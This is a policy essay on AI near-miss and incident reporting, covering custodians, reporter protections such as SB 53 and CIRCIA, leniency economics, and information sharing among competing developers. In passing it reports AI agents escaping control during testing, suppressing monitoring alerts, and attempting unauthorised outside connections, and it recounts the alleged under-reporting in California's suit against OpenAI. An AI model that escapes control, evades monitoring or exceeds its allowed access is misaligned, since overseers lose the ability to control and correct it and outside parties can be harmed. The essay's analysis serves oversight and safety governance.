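The federal government has started to build a reporting channel before settling who should hold the reports. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, divided incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction. An attack could count if it "imminently" jeopardised a system, but the working definition of a malfunction required that it had "caused harm", which left out the near misses most like those in aviation.

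NIST published its account of the workshop, Internal Report 8621, in November. The agency's bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), records that more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere attended. It lists information sharing as an area for future work, along with clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. Those responsibilities matter in the payment example, where the firm controls the agent's login, the developer understands the model, and neither has agreed to tell the other about a close call.

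By October, guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA included near misses. The last three of its ten practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly. The guidance also advises companies to set criteria for incidents and near misses in advance, and to open a channel for outsiders to report events. Services Australia, or the clerk in the payment example, could use such a channel to reach a developer directly.

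Hoefer explains that the guidance provides for sharing information about incidents and near misses with all three agencies, so the developer whose firewall blocked an agent could report it voluntarily today. But voluntary guidance cannot stop a regulator or a court from using the report, and the three agencies have very different roles. They also describe incidents slightly differently. The joint guidance includes events that affect nobody outside the company, while the NSA press release refers to actions "with real-world impacts". A cautious company could conclude from the press release that a blocked connection was not worth reporting.

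The White House is designing a second process, which will cover breaches, hacks and other incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned the design of the process to the Pentagon's Emil Michael. The meeting also began a 120-day period for the task force's work, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period would end around 12 February 2027.

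Michael may not hold the reports himself. If they went to his department, the Pentagon, its position would be almost the reverse of NASA's. The Pentagon buys AI, uses it in military operations and contains the NSA. A company competing for a defence contract might hesitate to tell a possible customer that its agent had escaped its controls. Moving the reports up to the task force would not solve this problem, because its chairman, Clayton, oversees the intelligence agencies.

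The task force has since tried a softer approach, though accounts of its 12 November meeting differ. Emergent wrote that it urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months for AI companies that report critical incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, described a discussion of encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. These would be quite different systems. Under the second, the bank that stopped the duplicate $80,000 payment could report a criminal who used AI against it, but might not be able to report a customer's faulty agent.

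The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats, may lapse. Groups representing infrastructure operators asked Congress to renew it for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). A custodian that relied on temporary legislation would have to warn reporters that its promises might expire.

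According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), the task force and company leaders set deadlines on 3 December for four goals of their nonbinding accord. The deadline for hiring external safety auditors is the end of the month. Auditors could later check whether a company's reports matched its logs. For now, companies still decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November.

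### A trial of two custodians

The government could test how much the custodian matters before choosing one. Several developers and a larger group of deployers, such as banks, could agree to a year-long trial. The organisers would randomly assign teams to report either to a regulator or to a body with no enforcement powers. Both groups would use the same form, have the same legal protection and get feedback equally quickly, so that any difference in their reporting was more likely to come from the custodian.

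A simple count of reports would be misleading, because one group's agents might misbehave more often. The organisers could instead stage harmless near misses, such as an agent trying to open a blocked connection, and measure the share that staff report. Staff would know that some events during the year were staged, but not which ones. If the organisers staged 40 events for each custodian, and staff reported 12 to the regulator and 24 to the neutral body, the reporting rates would be 30 and 60 percent. The 30-point difference would have a margin of error of about 21 points either way if the events were independent. Teams in the same company influence each other, so the true margin would be wider and the trial would probably need more events.

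Candour is harder to measure but could be more important. Readers who did not know where a report had been sent could record whether it admitted the writer's own mistake, mentioned earlier warnings or explained a decision that could not be understood from the logs. They could also compare reports of real events with the logs to see what people had left out.

The trial would have weaknesses. Colleagues would talk about the two channels, companies that volunteered would probably be more open than the rest, and people might behave better while they knew they were being studied. It could still help Congress decide who should hold the reports. If the regulator received as many reports as the neutral body, and they were as frank, Congress could choose mainly on skill and cost. If engineers told the neutral body much more, even with identical legal protection, a promise from an enforcer would be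 a poor substitute for keeping the reports elsewhere.

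## What protection reporters would get

A neutral custodian can keep a near-miss report from a regulator, but it cannot stop a company from firing the engineer who sent the report, or a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copy. Reporters need other protections against those risks, and which ones they need depends on what they have to lose.

Pilots fear losing their licences, but AI engineers don't have licences and are more likely to fear dismissal or the terms of a secrecy agreement. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's exit paperwork let the company cancel the vested shares of former staff who criticised it. OpenAI then dropped that term. Companies fear fines and lawsuits. Outside researchers fear that a developer will close their accounts or threaten to sue them for breaking its terms of use.

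### Four kinds of protection

A ban on retaliation stops an employer from punishing someone for reporting. A waiver of penalties stops a regulator from fining the company or the person responsible. An evidentiary privilege keeps the report from being used as evidence in court, including in private lawsuits, which regulators don't control. An exemption from public-records law stops journalists and competitors from getting the report by requesting it from the agency that holds it.

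None of these protections substitutes for another. A plaintiff may still subpoena a report that a journalist cannot request, and a company with a full waiver of fines can still fire the engineer whose report embarrassed it.

| Law or proposal | Retaliation | Penalties | Use in court | Public-records requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Ban covers some safety staff | No waiver | No privilege | Reports are exempt |
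| EU AI Act | Ban covers people who report breaches of the Act | No waiver | No privilege, though a report is not an admission | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| SAFE draft | No protection | No waiver | No privilege | Records laws do not usually apply to a private body |
| Shrishak | No specific protection | Limited immunity from fines | No privilege | Public database without reporters' identities |
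| Stein-Perlman and colleagues | No specific protection | No punishment | Protection from liability in some cases | Confidentiality for some reports |
| NIST hub (Croxton and colleagues) | Protection for employees | "Steps" to limit retribution, but no waiver | No privilege | Only staff know reporters' names |

SAFE offers reporters the least protection. Axios noted that the draft has no formal safe harbour, and the Linux Foundation wants the exchange to respect existing "legal, contractual, and regulatory obligations". An engineer's secrecy agreement is a contractual obligation, so SAFE would leave it in place. Moran's federal bill would protect companies the most, because it would bar regulators and courts from using a report against the company that filed it.

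### What SB 53 does for engineers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) probably gives individuals the strongest protection of any of these AI laws. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who makes a protected disclosure, and from using a contract to prevent one. The employee can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. NIST would presumably count as a federal authority, but a charity or an industry exchange would not, so an engineer who wrote to SAFE would not have this protection.

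An employee who sues must show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. A court can block the punishment while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up. It can also award legal fees to an employee who wins.

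Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation and share the disclosures with directors and officers every quarter, except that anyone accused in a disclosure doesn't receive it. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, called the law a step forward for giving employees a secure channel and making companies post notices of employees' rights.

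The protection covers few people, though. It applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude an engineer who was running an agent when it misbehaved. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

SB 53's whistleblower protection also covers few near misses. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An agent's blocked attempt to reach an ordinary server would rarely meet the second test. It could meet the first if a large developer had promised a control in its published safety framework but never installed it, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.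 An engineer would need to know the framework fairly well to notice the violation.

California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, but only if they reasonably believe that someone has broken a law or regulation. Neither statute protects the clerk in the payment example, because her employer is not a frontier developer and paying a supplier twice is not illegal.

The EU's whistleblower directive has a similar limit. It protects employees, contractors and former staff, and the AI Act extends it to people who report infringements of the Act. But most near misses breach no duty under the Act, so they are not infringements.

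### What stays secret

SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from California's public-records law: reports of critical safety incidents, companies' summaries of the risks of internal use, and reports from covered employees. The legislature reasoned that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may still send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. That list does not include the employee's identity, although the attorney general must protect it in an annual public summary. An engineer might reasonably want the same protection when the full report is shared.

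In the EU, a company's main reassurance is the Commission's statement that filing a serious-incident report on a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission said this when it published a template for such reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm compared this with EU data-protection law, where notifying a breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubted whether the principle would hold in practice.

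Even if it holds, this protection is weak, because a claimant does not need an admission of fault if the company's root cause analysis already explains in writing what went wrong. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence to someone injured by its product. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The Commission has no power to waive the injured person's claim.

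Secrecy can also fail for technical reasons. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what reports of attacks on AI agents should contain. The experts warned that reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system. A complete report might include an agent's memory, messages and permissions, so a thief could learn a lot from it.

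### How other industries protect organisations

An airline can avoid a civil penalty under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program only if it reports a violation before the FAA learns of it. The violation must be inadvertent and must not suggest that the airline is unfit to fly. The airline must stop the violation immediately, then carry out a lasting fix that the FAA accepts and check later that it worked. ASRS requires none of this follow-up, because a pilot usually cannot redesign the system that misled them.

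Airline employees report through the Aviation Safety Action Program. At each participating airline, a committee decides by consensus whether to accept a report. The committee has one member from the FAA, one from the company and usually one from the employees' union. It rejects reports involving crime, drugs or alcohol, deliberate falsification, or intentional disregard for safety. For reports it accepts, it recommends remedies such as retraining. An AI version would need someone else to represent employees on the committee, since few AI engineers have a union.

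These programmes protect reporters from the regulator much better than from the courts. A federal judge in Florida recognised a limited privilege for pilots' reports under an early reporting programme after an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, but another federal judge refused to recognise one after a Comair jet crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. An airline therefore could not be sure a candid report would stay out of a lawsuit.

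Congress removed much of that doubt for healthcare. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send reports of errors and close calls to a "patient safety organisation", which analyses them. If a nurse picks up the wrong drug and notices just before injecting it, the hospital's report and the organisation's analysis are privileged in federal and state proceedings, with narrow exceptions, such as evidence of a crime that prosecutors cannot get elsewhere. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly reveals this material unlawfully can be fined, and the hospital may not punish the nurse for reporting in good faith.

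The patient's medical chart and the hospital's other original records are not privileged, so a patient who is harmed can still find out what happened. In AI, the agent's logs would be the equivalent of the chart, while the privilege would cover the developer's engineers' explanation of why the approval step was missing.

The boundary has caused years of litigation. Florida's supreme court ruled in 2017 that a hospital could not use the federal privilege to withhold records that state law required it to keep. An AI law that made near-miss reports compulsory would therefore have to explicitly make those reports privileged, or the duty to report could cancel the protection.

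The health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59 percent of general acute-care hospitals in Medicare worked with a patient safety organisation, and that nearly all of those found it valuable. This is only moderate evidence that the privilege encourages hospitals to take part, because they also had a commercial reason to join. Insurers on the federal health exchanges may contract with larger hospitals only if the hospitals use such an organisation or an accepted alternative.

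The closest precedent in subject matter is CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which is the law behind CISA's unfinished reporting rule. It combines a duty to report with protections for the company that complies:

- No federal, state or local government may use information that it obtained solely through the report to regulate or punish the company, unless the regulator lets companies satisfy its own reporting rules by filing with CISA.
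- Nobody can use the report in court or demand it in a lawsuit. The same goes for drafts and other documents that the company created solely to prepare it.
- The report is exempt from federal and state public-records laws.
- Filing does not waive trade-secret protection or any other legal privilege.

If a company doesn't report, the statute lets CISA subpoena the information and pass what it learns to regulators and prosecutors. Two companies with the same breach could therefore face quite different legal risks depending on whether they reported on time. Until the rule takes effect, nobody will know whether this difference makes compulsory reports more candid.

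### When it pays to report

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the economics of leniency in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). If someone who has broken a rule faces a penalty *s* when caught, and is caught with probability *p*, the expected penalty for staying silent is *ps*. A rational offender therefore reports whenever the penalty for coming forward, *r*, is less than *ps*.

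The state can set *r* just below *ps*. Offenders will then report, but anyone deciding whether to break the rule still expects to pay about *ps*, so deterrence hardly changes. The state saves the cost of investigating people who report. Offenders who dislike risk also gain, because they pay a smaller, certain amount instead of risking the full penalty. Robert Innes later added that early reports let people repair damage sooner. For near misses this is the main benefit, since there is still time to prevent the accident.

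The California developer whose firewall stopped an agent from connecting to another company's server could be fined under SB 53 if it had promised in its safety framework that a person would approve every outside connection, but never built the approval step. The fine for breaking the framework can reach $1 million, even though the blocked connection is not itself reportable. SB 53 does not guarantee a smaller fine for developers that come forward, although the amount depends on how severe the violation was.

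Suppose the company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the state will discover the failure and impose the full fine. Filing a report would cost $40,000 in staff and lawyers' time. A near miss leaves no victim to sue, but a similar failure might hurt someone later, and the report would then prove that the company knew about the weakness. The company's lawyers estimate a 2 percent chance of such a lawsuit and think the report would add $10 million to the award, for an expected cost of $200,000.

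| Choice | Expected fine | Cost of preparing the report | Added cost of a later lawsuit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Report with no protection | $1,000,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 | $1,240,000 |
| Report with the fine waived | $0 | $40,000 | $200,000 | $240,000 |
| Report with the fine waived and the report privileged | $0 | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

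The company would report if there were no lawsuit and the state cut the fine below $60,000. With the lawsuit, even waiving the whole fine is not enough, because the regulator cannot waive someone else's claim. A waiver alone would work if the chance of discovery rose above 24 percent, so inspections could partly replace a privilege. A jury might also punish the company more severely for hiding a known weakness, which would make silence less attractive than it looks here.

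The last row is too generous if the aim is also to make companies careful, because breaking the framework now costs the company $40,000 instead of an expected $100,000. A fine of slightly under $60,000 for companies that report would restore most of that difference and still make reporting the cheaper choice.

Leniency works badly when discovery is very unlikely. If the chance of discovery is 1 percent, silence costs only an expected $10,000, and even the fully protected report is not worth filing. IAPS suggested a bond, which developers would pay before joining a reporting framework and get back in stages if they took part in good faith. The bond would give developers more to lose, but a company that hid a near miss would lose it only if somebody found out.

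Employees who feel safe enough to report can change that. If 20 engineers know about the missing approval step and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, there is about an 18 percent chance that at least one will. That is high enough to make the fully protected report the cheaper choice.

### Designing a safe harbour

GovAI wants policymakers to pilot a safe harbour that would make it easier for companies to comply with compulsory near-miss reporting. A pilot is sensible because nobody has measured how much leniency AI companies need, and a legislature may find it hard to withdraw an immunity once companies rely on it.

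The terms could be based on the precedents. A developer would qualify if the event was unintended and harmed nobody outside the company, and if it reported the event within a week, before officials heard about it from anyone else. It would also have to fix the cause and keep the logs. In return, the regulator would charge a small fixed fine or none, and nobody could use the report against the company or the engineers described in it. A second event with the same cause would get no leniency, so that a company couldn't repeatedly get leniency for reporting a missing approval step without adding it.

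The federal task force's reported idea of limiting liability for 12 months would protect reporters less than this. A federal agency can restrain its own enforcement, but it needs Congress to stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff. A company with an event to report near the end of the 12 months might also wonder what the agency would do once they were over.

IAPS proposed a broader promise in 2024, to protect companies "from legal liability arising from participation in the reporting framework". Read narrowly, this would stop anyone from suing a company for filing a report, for instance because it revealed a partner's confidential information. A company's lawyers would prefer to read it as covering liability for the reported event itself, so legislators would need to specify which they meant.

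### Researchers outside the companies

A researcher who tests someone else's model may break its terms of use by doing what makes the test informative. Midjourney, an image-generation company, banned the artist Reid Southen's accounts while he was showing that its model could produce near-copies of film frames. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) argues that the lack of legal protection is one reason flaws go unreported, and offers template language that developers can adopt to protect good-faith research.

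This built on an earlier argument that good-faith AI security research deserves legal protection. Zhu and colleagues recall that argument in their announcement of FLARE-AI. The 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* divided the idea into two promises. In a legal safe harbour, the developer agrees not to sue researchers who follow its rules for disclosing flaws. In a technical safe harbour, it agrees not to suspend their accounts for that research. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is of little use if they lose access to the model.

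The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy does not bind private companies, and it is unclear how far it covers testing whether a payment agent ignores its approval rule, because that is not a conventional security flaw. Companies that signed the EU Code go a little further by promising not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators to whom they give access. The promise applies only if the evaluators do not misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat.

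Conditions like these are necessary because an attacker who gets caught will also claim to be a researcher. A developer could ask researchers to register tests beforehand, but this would not help someone who comes across a near miss by accident. Better evidence of that person's good faith is that they stopped once they had shown the problem and reported it quickly.

### The case against immunity

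Leniency can go wrong even when a programme's conditions are sound, if officials don't enforce them. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed to the FAA that it had missed inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. The disclosure programme required it to stop the violation at once, but it flew the aircraft on another 1,451 flights over about a week, and an FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure anyway. Six of the aircraft turned out to have cracks. The public learned of this only because FAA inspectors took the story to Congress. The agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million and settled for $7.5 million.

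Immunity can also deprive people who are later harmed of evidence. If an agent empties a supplier's bank account, the supplier will want to know whether the developer had seen a similar agent try it six months before. A near-miss report might be the clearest proof, but if it is privileged, the supplier would have to reconstruct the same facts from logs, and a small company may not be able to afford the experts.

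The developers asking for protection are among the most valuable companies in the world, and governments have few ways to restrain them other than liability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for a framework in which federal evaluators could not block a model's release. Allowing a company to cancel its liability by filing a report would remove that backstop.

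California's lawsuit against OpenAI best illustrates what is at stake. Within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve all related materials, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August, and California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and that it misled the public about its safeguards.

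OpenAI told the attorney general's investigators about more than 80 occasions on which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The public learned of more than 50 others only because the state had the power to investigate. The complaint also says that OpenAI responded to subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reported a company spokesperson's response that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab had found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

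The fines may matter less than California's other demands. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants, so one violation for each of 80 incidents would come to $400,000, though a court could find many more violations if it counted the people OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order the company to change how it tests models. Under a law that barred any action over an event a company had reported, OpenAI could have prevented that order by filing 80 reports, even if Hugging Face's own records proved the state's case.

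But the suit also supports the companies' side of the argument. Boone notes that the suit cites OpenAI's own early October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Lawyers at other developers will have noticed that a voluntary disclosure became evidence within about six weeks. SB 53 would not reassure them, because its duties do not limit the remedies available under other laws.

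### Protecting the report but not the facts

Supporters of leniency can accept most of these objections and still defend a narrower protection. ASRS excludes accidents and crimes, and its waiver does not cover deliberate violations. A safe harbour on similar terms would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because another company suffered a real intrusion. Some of the other 80 events might have qualified if the agents never affected anyone outside OpenAI.

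Excluding deliberate conduct from protection is harder when the reporter is a company than when it is a pilot. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, but it chose to test them with some safeguards turned off. A better standard might be whether the company had already seen the same weakness and not fixed it. Under that standard, Southwest's first missed inspection could have been inadvertent, but the flights after its disclosure could not.

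CIRCIA and the patient safety law protect the report but leave the underlying records available. Under such a rule, California could still have subpoenaed OpenAI's logs, used Hugging Face's evidence and sued over misleading public promises. Only the confidential report and anything written solely to prepare it would have been off limits.

How well this works depends on what officials may do with a lead. The FAA may not use anything derived from an ASRS report, while CIRCIA restricts only information that a government obtained solely through the report. This difference could matter a lot when an agent never left its developer's network, because the report may be the state's only reason to ask for the logs. A ban on following up would then amount to nearly full immunity. That immunity is reasonable if it lets officials hear about a blocked connection that hurt nobody, but they should be free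 to follow the lead if an agent has entered someone else's system.

Companies also have to preserve the logs. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that incident evidence may have to meet the standards of a court, and that the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping certain logs may run out before anyone recognises a slow attack. According to act legal, the EU Code requires signatories to keep serious-incident documentation for at least five years. A safe harbour for near misses could set the same minimum and withdraw protection from any company that deleted the logs early.

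## Whether competing developers would share

A safe harbour can remove the fear of a fine or a lawsuit, but a developer also has a commercial reason to keep a near miss to itself, because it bears the cost of reporting while its competitors get most of the benefit.

### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B have each had a near miss that reveals a weakness the other also has but hasn't noticed. Each must decide whether to tell the other. The figures here are invented:

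- Sending a report costs the sender $3 million: $2 million in lost business when customers hear about it, and $1 million in technical secrets.
- Receiving a report saves the recipient $2 million in finding the weakness for itself, and lowers its chance of a serious accident by one percentage point.
- An accident would cost the company that had it $400 million. It would also cost the other company $100 million, because customers and lawmakers would become warier of AI in general.

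A's report is worth $6 million to B (the $2 million saving plus 1 percent of $400 million). A gets back only 1 percent of $100 million, or $1 million, so reporting leaves it $2 million worse off.

| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | A gains $4 million, B gains $4 million | A loses $2 million, B gains $6 million |
| **A stays silent** | A gains $6 million, B loses $2 million | Neither gains anything |

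Whatever B does, A is $2 million better off staying silent, and the same is true for B. Both therefore stay silent and gain nothing, although each would have gained $4 million if both had reported. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Let *c* be the cost of sending a report, *d* how much the report lowers the rival's chance of an accident, and *E* what the rival's accident would cost the sender. Reporting pays only if *dE* is greater than *c*. Here *dE* is $1 million and *c* is $3 million, so reporting does not pay.

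A confidential custodian can reduce *c*. If it keeps the sender's name from customers and removes most of the secrets, the cost might fall to $600,000, and A would gain $400,000 by reporting, regardless of what B did. But confidentiality does not help if A would benefit from B's accident. If customers leaving B brought A $150 million in profit, A would come out ahead despite its $100 million loss from the accident, and would not want to help B even if reporting were free.

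A legal duty to report would instead penalize silence. If the state has a 10 percent chance of discovering a hidden near miss, the fine has to exceed $20 million to outweigh the $2 million that A saves by staying silent. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million. A much smaller fine would be enough if a custodian had already removed most of the cost of reporting.

Companies that expect to deal with each other for years can also enforce sharing themselves, if each stops sharing when it catches the other withholding reports. A company that withholds a report gains $2 million now but, if caught, loses $4 million in every later year. If it values each year at 90 percent of the year before, sharing can last if the other company has at least about a 6 percent chance each year of noticing. If it values next year at only half of this one, perhaps because it thinks the race to build the most powerful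 AI will soon be over, that chance has to be at least 50 percent. That would be hard to achieve, because a company that hides its near misses looks much like one that has none.

The two-firm game may understate A's incentive to report. With six developers, A's report could reach five companies with the same weakness. If an accident at any of them would cost A $100 million, A gets back $5 million, more than the report cost. But if several of the six have had the same near miss, each can wait for another to report it.

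### What economists concluded about security breaches

Economists studied a similar problem after the US government began encouraging companies to share information about computer break-ins. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that can each benefit from the other's security spending. When they share, each can reach the same level of protection for less money, so each spends less. Whether sharing makes a firm more secure depends on how well the other firm's information can replace its own efforts.

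Without a further incentive, each firm breaks the agreement and relies on the other's spending. Gordon and colleagues found this even though they assumed that neither firm profits from a security breach at the other. They noted that such profits would be another reason not to share. Free-riding would be especially damaging in an exchange of near misses, because a developer that relied on its rivals' reports and cut its own monitoring would soon have no reports to send.

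Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, better security attracts customers, and a firm suffers less from leaks if its rival has shared too. When one firm shares more, the other responds by sharing more and investing more in security. The incentive to share is stronger when customers can easily switch between the firms' products, which seems to be true of the leading AI models.

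Whether competing developers would share depends on whether customers reward the industry for it. Customers, particularly banks and hospitals, might prefer a developer that belongs to a respected exchange, even though they cannot see the confidential reports. Gal-Or and Ghose found that firms share more when they join one after another than when they decide at the same time, because the first firm's commitment encourages the second to share. One large developer could therefore do more good by committing publicly than by waiting for all its rivals to agree. Even then, firms would share less than would be best for society, so a government would have to add incentives.

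Both papers are theoretical, and they differ mainly on whether sharing brings in customers. Nobody has measured this for AI near misses.

### Hiding one developer among six

In the game, the custodian helps mainly by hiding who sent the report. This is much easier in aviation than in AI. US controllers handle roughly 45,000 flights a day, so an ASRS record that leaves out the airport and gives only the month and a six-hour period could match about 340,000 flights. If the record also names a type of aircraft that makes 1 percent of those flights, it could still match about 3,400.

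Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so two or three details in a report may identify the company that sent it. Suppose a custodian receives the report about the firewall that stopped an agent from reaching another company's server, and six developers could have sent it. The numbers below are also invented, and each row is for readers who already know the details in the rows above it.

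| Detail in the report | Developers it could still be | What the custodian could publish |
|---|---|---|
| The agent was looking for bugs in the developer's own software | 5 | An agent was doing a coding task |
| The firewall blocked it only because of a rule that an engineer had added for another purpose | 5 | The full detail |
| It ran on an unreleased model with a new memory feature | 2 | Nothing, unless the feature contributed to the event |
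| It happened on 9 March, during a shortage of computing power | 1 | It happened in the first half of the year, when computing power was short |

The firewall rule is probably the most useful detail to other developers, and it reveals nothing about the source. The date identifies the source and is of little use to them. The memory feature is the difficult case, because if it led the agent to look for computing power, rivals building something similar need to know.

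Competitors can also make good guesses about which developer filed an anonymous report. Engineers move between these companies and know each other's tools, and a few lines quoted from an agent's reasoning might reveal which family of models it came from. Wrong guesses cause harm too. After the summer of 2026, many readers would assume that any anonymous report of an escape came from OpenAI, which gives OpenAI a reason to dislike the scheme even when it has reported nothing.

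To hide the source better, the custodian could delay publication until several developers had released similar models, but rivals would remain exposed to the same failure in the meantime. It could instead pool reports and publish only once it had three of the same type. If such reports arrived every two months, the first would wait four months. The wait would be shorter if the custodian also pooled reports from the many businesses that run agents, since a firewall or login failure could then have come from any of them.

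In urgent cases, the custodian could disclose the type of failure without describing the incident. For example, it could ask every developer, including the one that sent the report, to search its logs for agents that had tried to make outside connections. Because every developer would receive the same request, it would not reveal who sent the report, and the answers would show how common the problem is.

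But too much editing can make A stay silent again. If A's edited report reduces the chance of an accident at B by only half a percentage point, A gets back $500,000 in the game, which is less than the $600,000 that reporting through the custodian costs.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and they found the fault in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions. The company had not sent them by 28 March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made much the same mistake at nearly full power and part of the core melted.

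By the end of that year the industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every US company that ran a nuclear plant joined. INPO analyses events at members' plants and sends the lessons to the other members. Teams that include staff from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and grade it.

Several pressures kept members involved:

- **Peers.** Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes meetings at which the chief executives learned how each other's plants had scored.
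- **Insurers.** The industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership and took the grades into account in its premiums.
- **Shared losses.** Under federal law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator must contribute. The maximum is now more than $150 million for each reactor it runs.
- **The regulator.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a plant that ignored INPO. In 1987 it shut Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left.

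In 1980 a typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of operation, and by the end of the 1990s it had fewer than one. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but the NRC also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident, and operators gained experience.

The comparison between nuclear power and AI is weakest on competition. Most nuclear operators in the 1980s sold electricity in territories where they had no rivals, so a company lost no customers by helping another. They had also learned from Three Mile Island that an accident at one plant could threaten them all. AI developers compete directly, and some might expect to gain from a rival's disgrace.

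A law could give AI developers a similar stake in each other's safety. Suppose it required each developer to pay $250 million towards the harm from a rival's serious accident. In the two-firm game, A's loss from an accident at B would rise from $100 million to $350 million. Reporting would then reduce A's expected losses by $3.5 million, which is more than the $3 million it costs, even without a confidential custodian. Developers would resist such a law, and careful ones could fairly object to paying for accidents caused by a rival's carelessness.

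### Airlines' flight data

Airlines compete for customers but still share safety data. Since 2007 they have pooled it through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which now covers more than 40 US airlines and about 99 percent of their commercial flights. Members contribute pilots' reports and data from aircraft recorders.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, holds the data. The FAA and the industry jointly decide what to study, and the programme's rules forbid using the data to punish airlines. An airline can compare its rate of unstable approaches, for example, with the average for all members, but it cannot see a particular competitor's rate. One early study of pooled cockpit terrain warnings found clusters on approaches in northern California, and the FAA then changed its procedures there.

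ASIAS suggests that de-identification can work when a few companies dominate, since the four largest airlines carry most US passengers. But it mainly shares averages over millions of flights. Averaging would not hide which airline had an unprecedented event, and many AI near misses are still unprecedented. Averages would suit more common events, such as a firewall blocking an agent, which could be reported as a rate per million tasks.

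Airlines also have a strong shared reputation to protect, because a crash makes people afraid of flying whichever airline was responsible. The industry has long held that its members should not compete on safety, whereas AI developers do. Anthropic in particular presents itself as more careful than its rivals, so their failures can support its marketing.

### Cyber threats

The federal government's system for sharing information about cyber threats resembles what many people propose for AI, and it has struggled. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the Department of Homeland Security built a voluntary network that automatically passes "indicators", such as the address of a malicious website, between agencies and companies.

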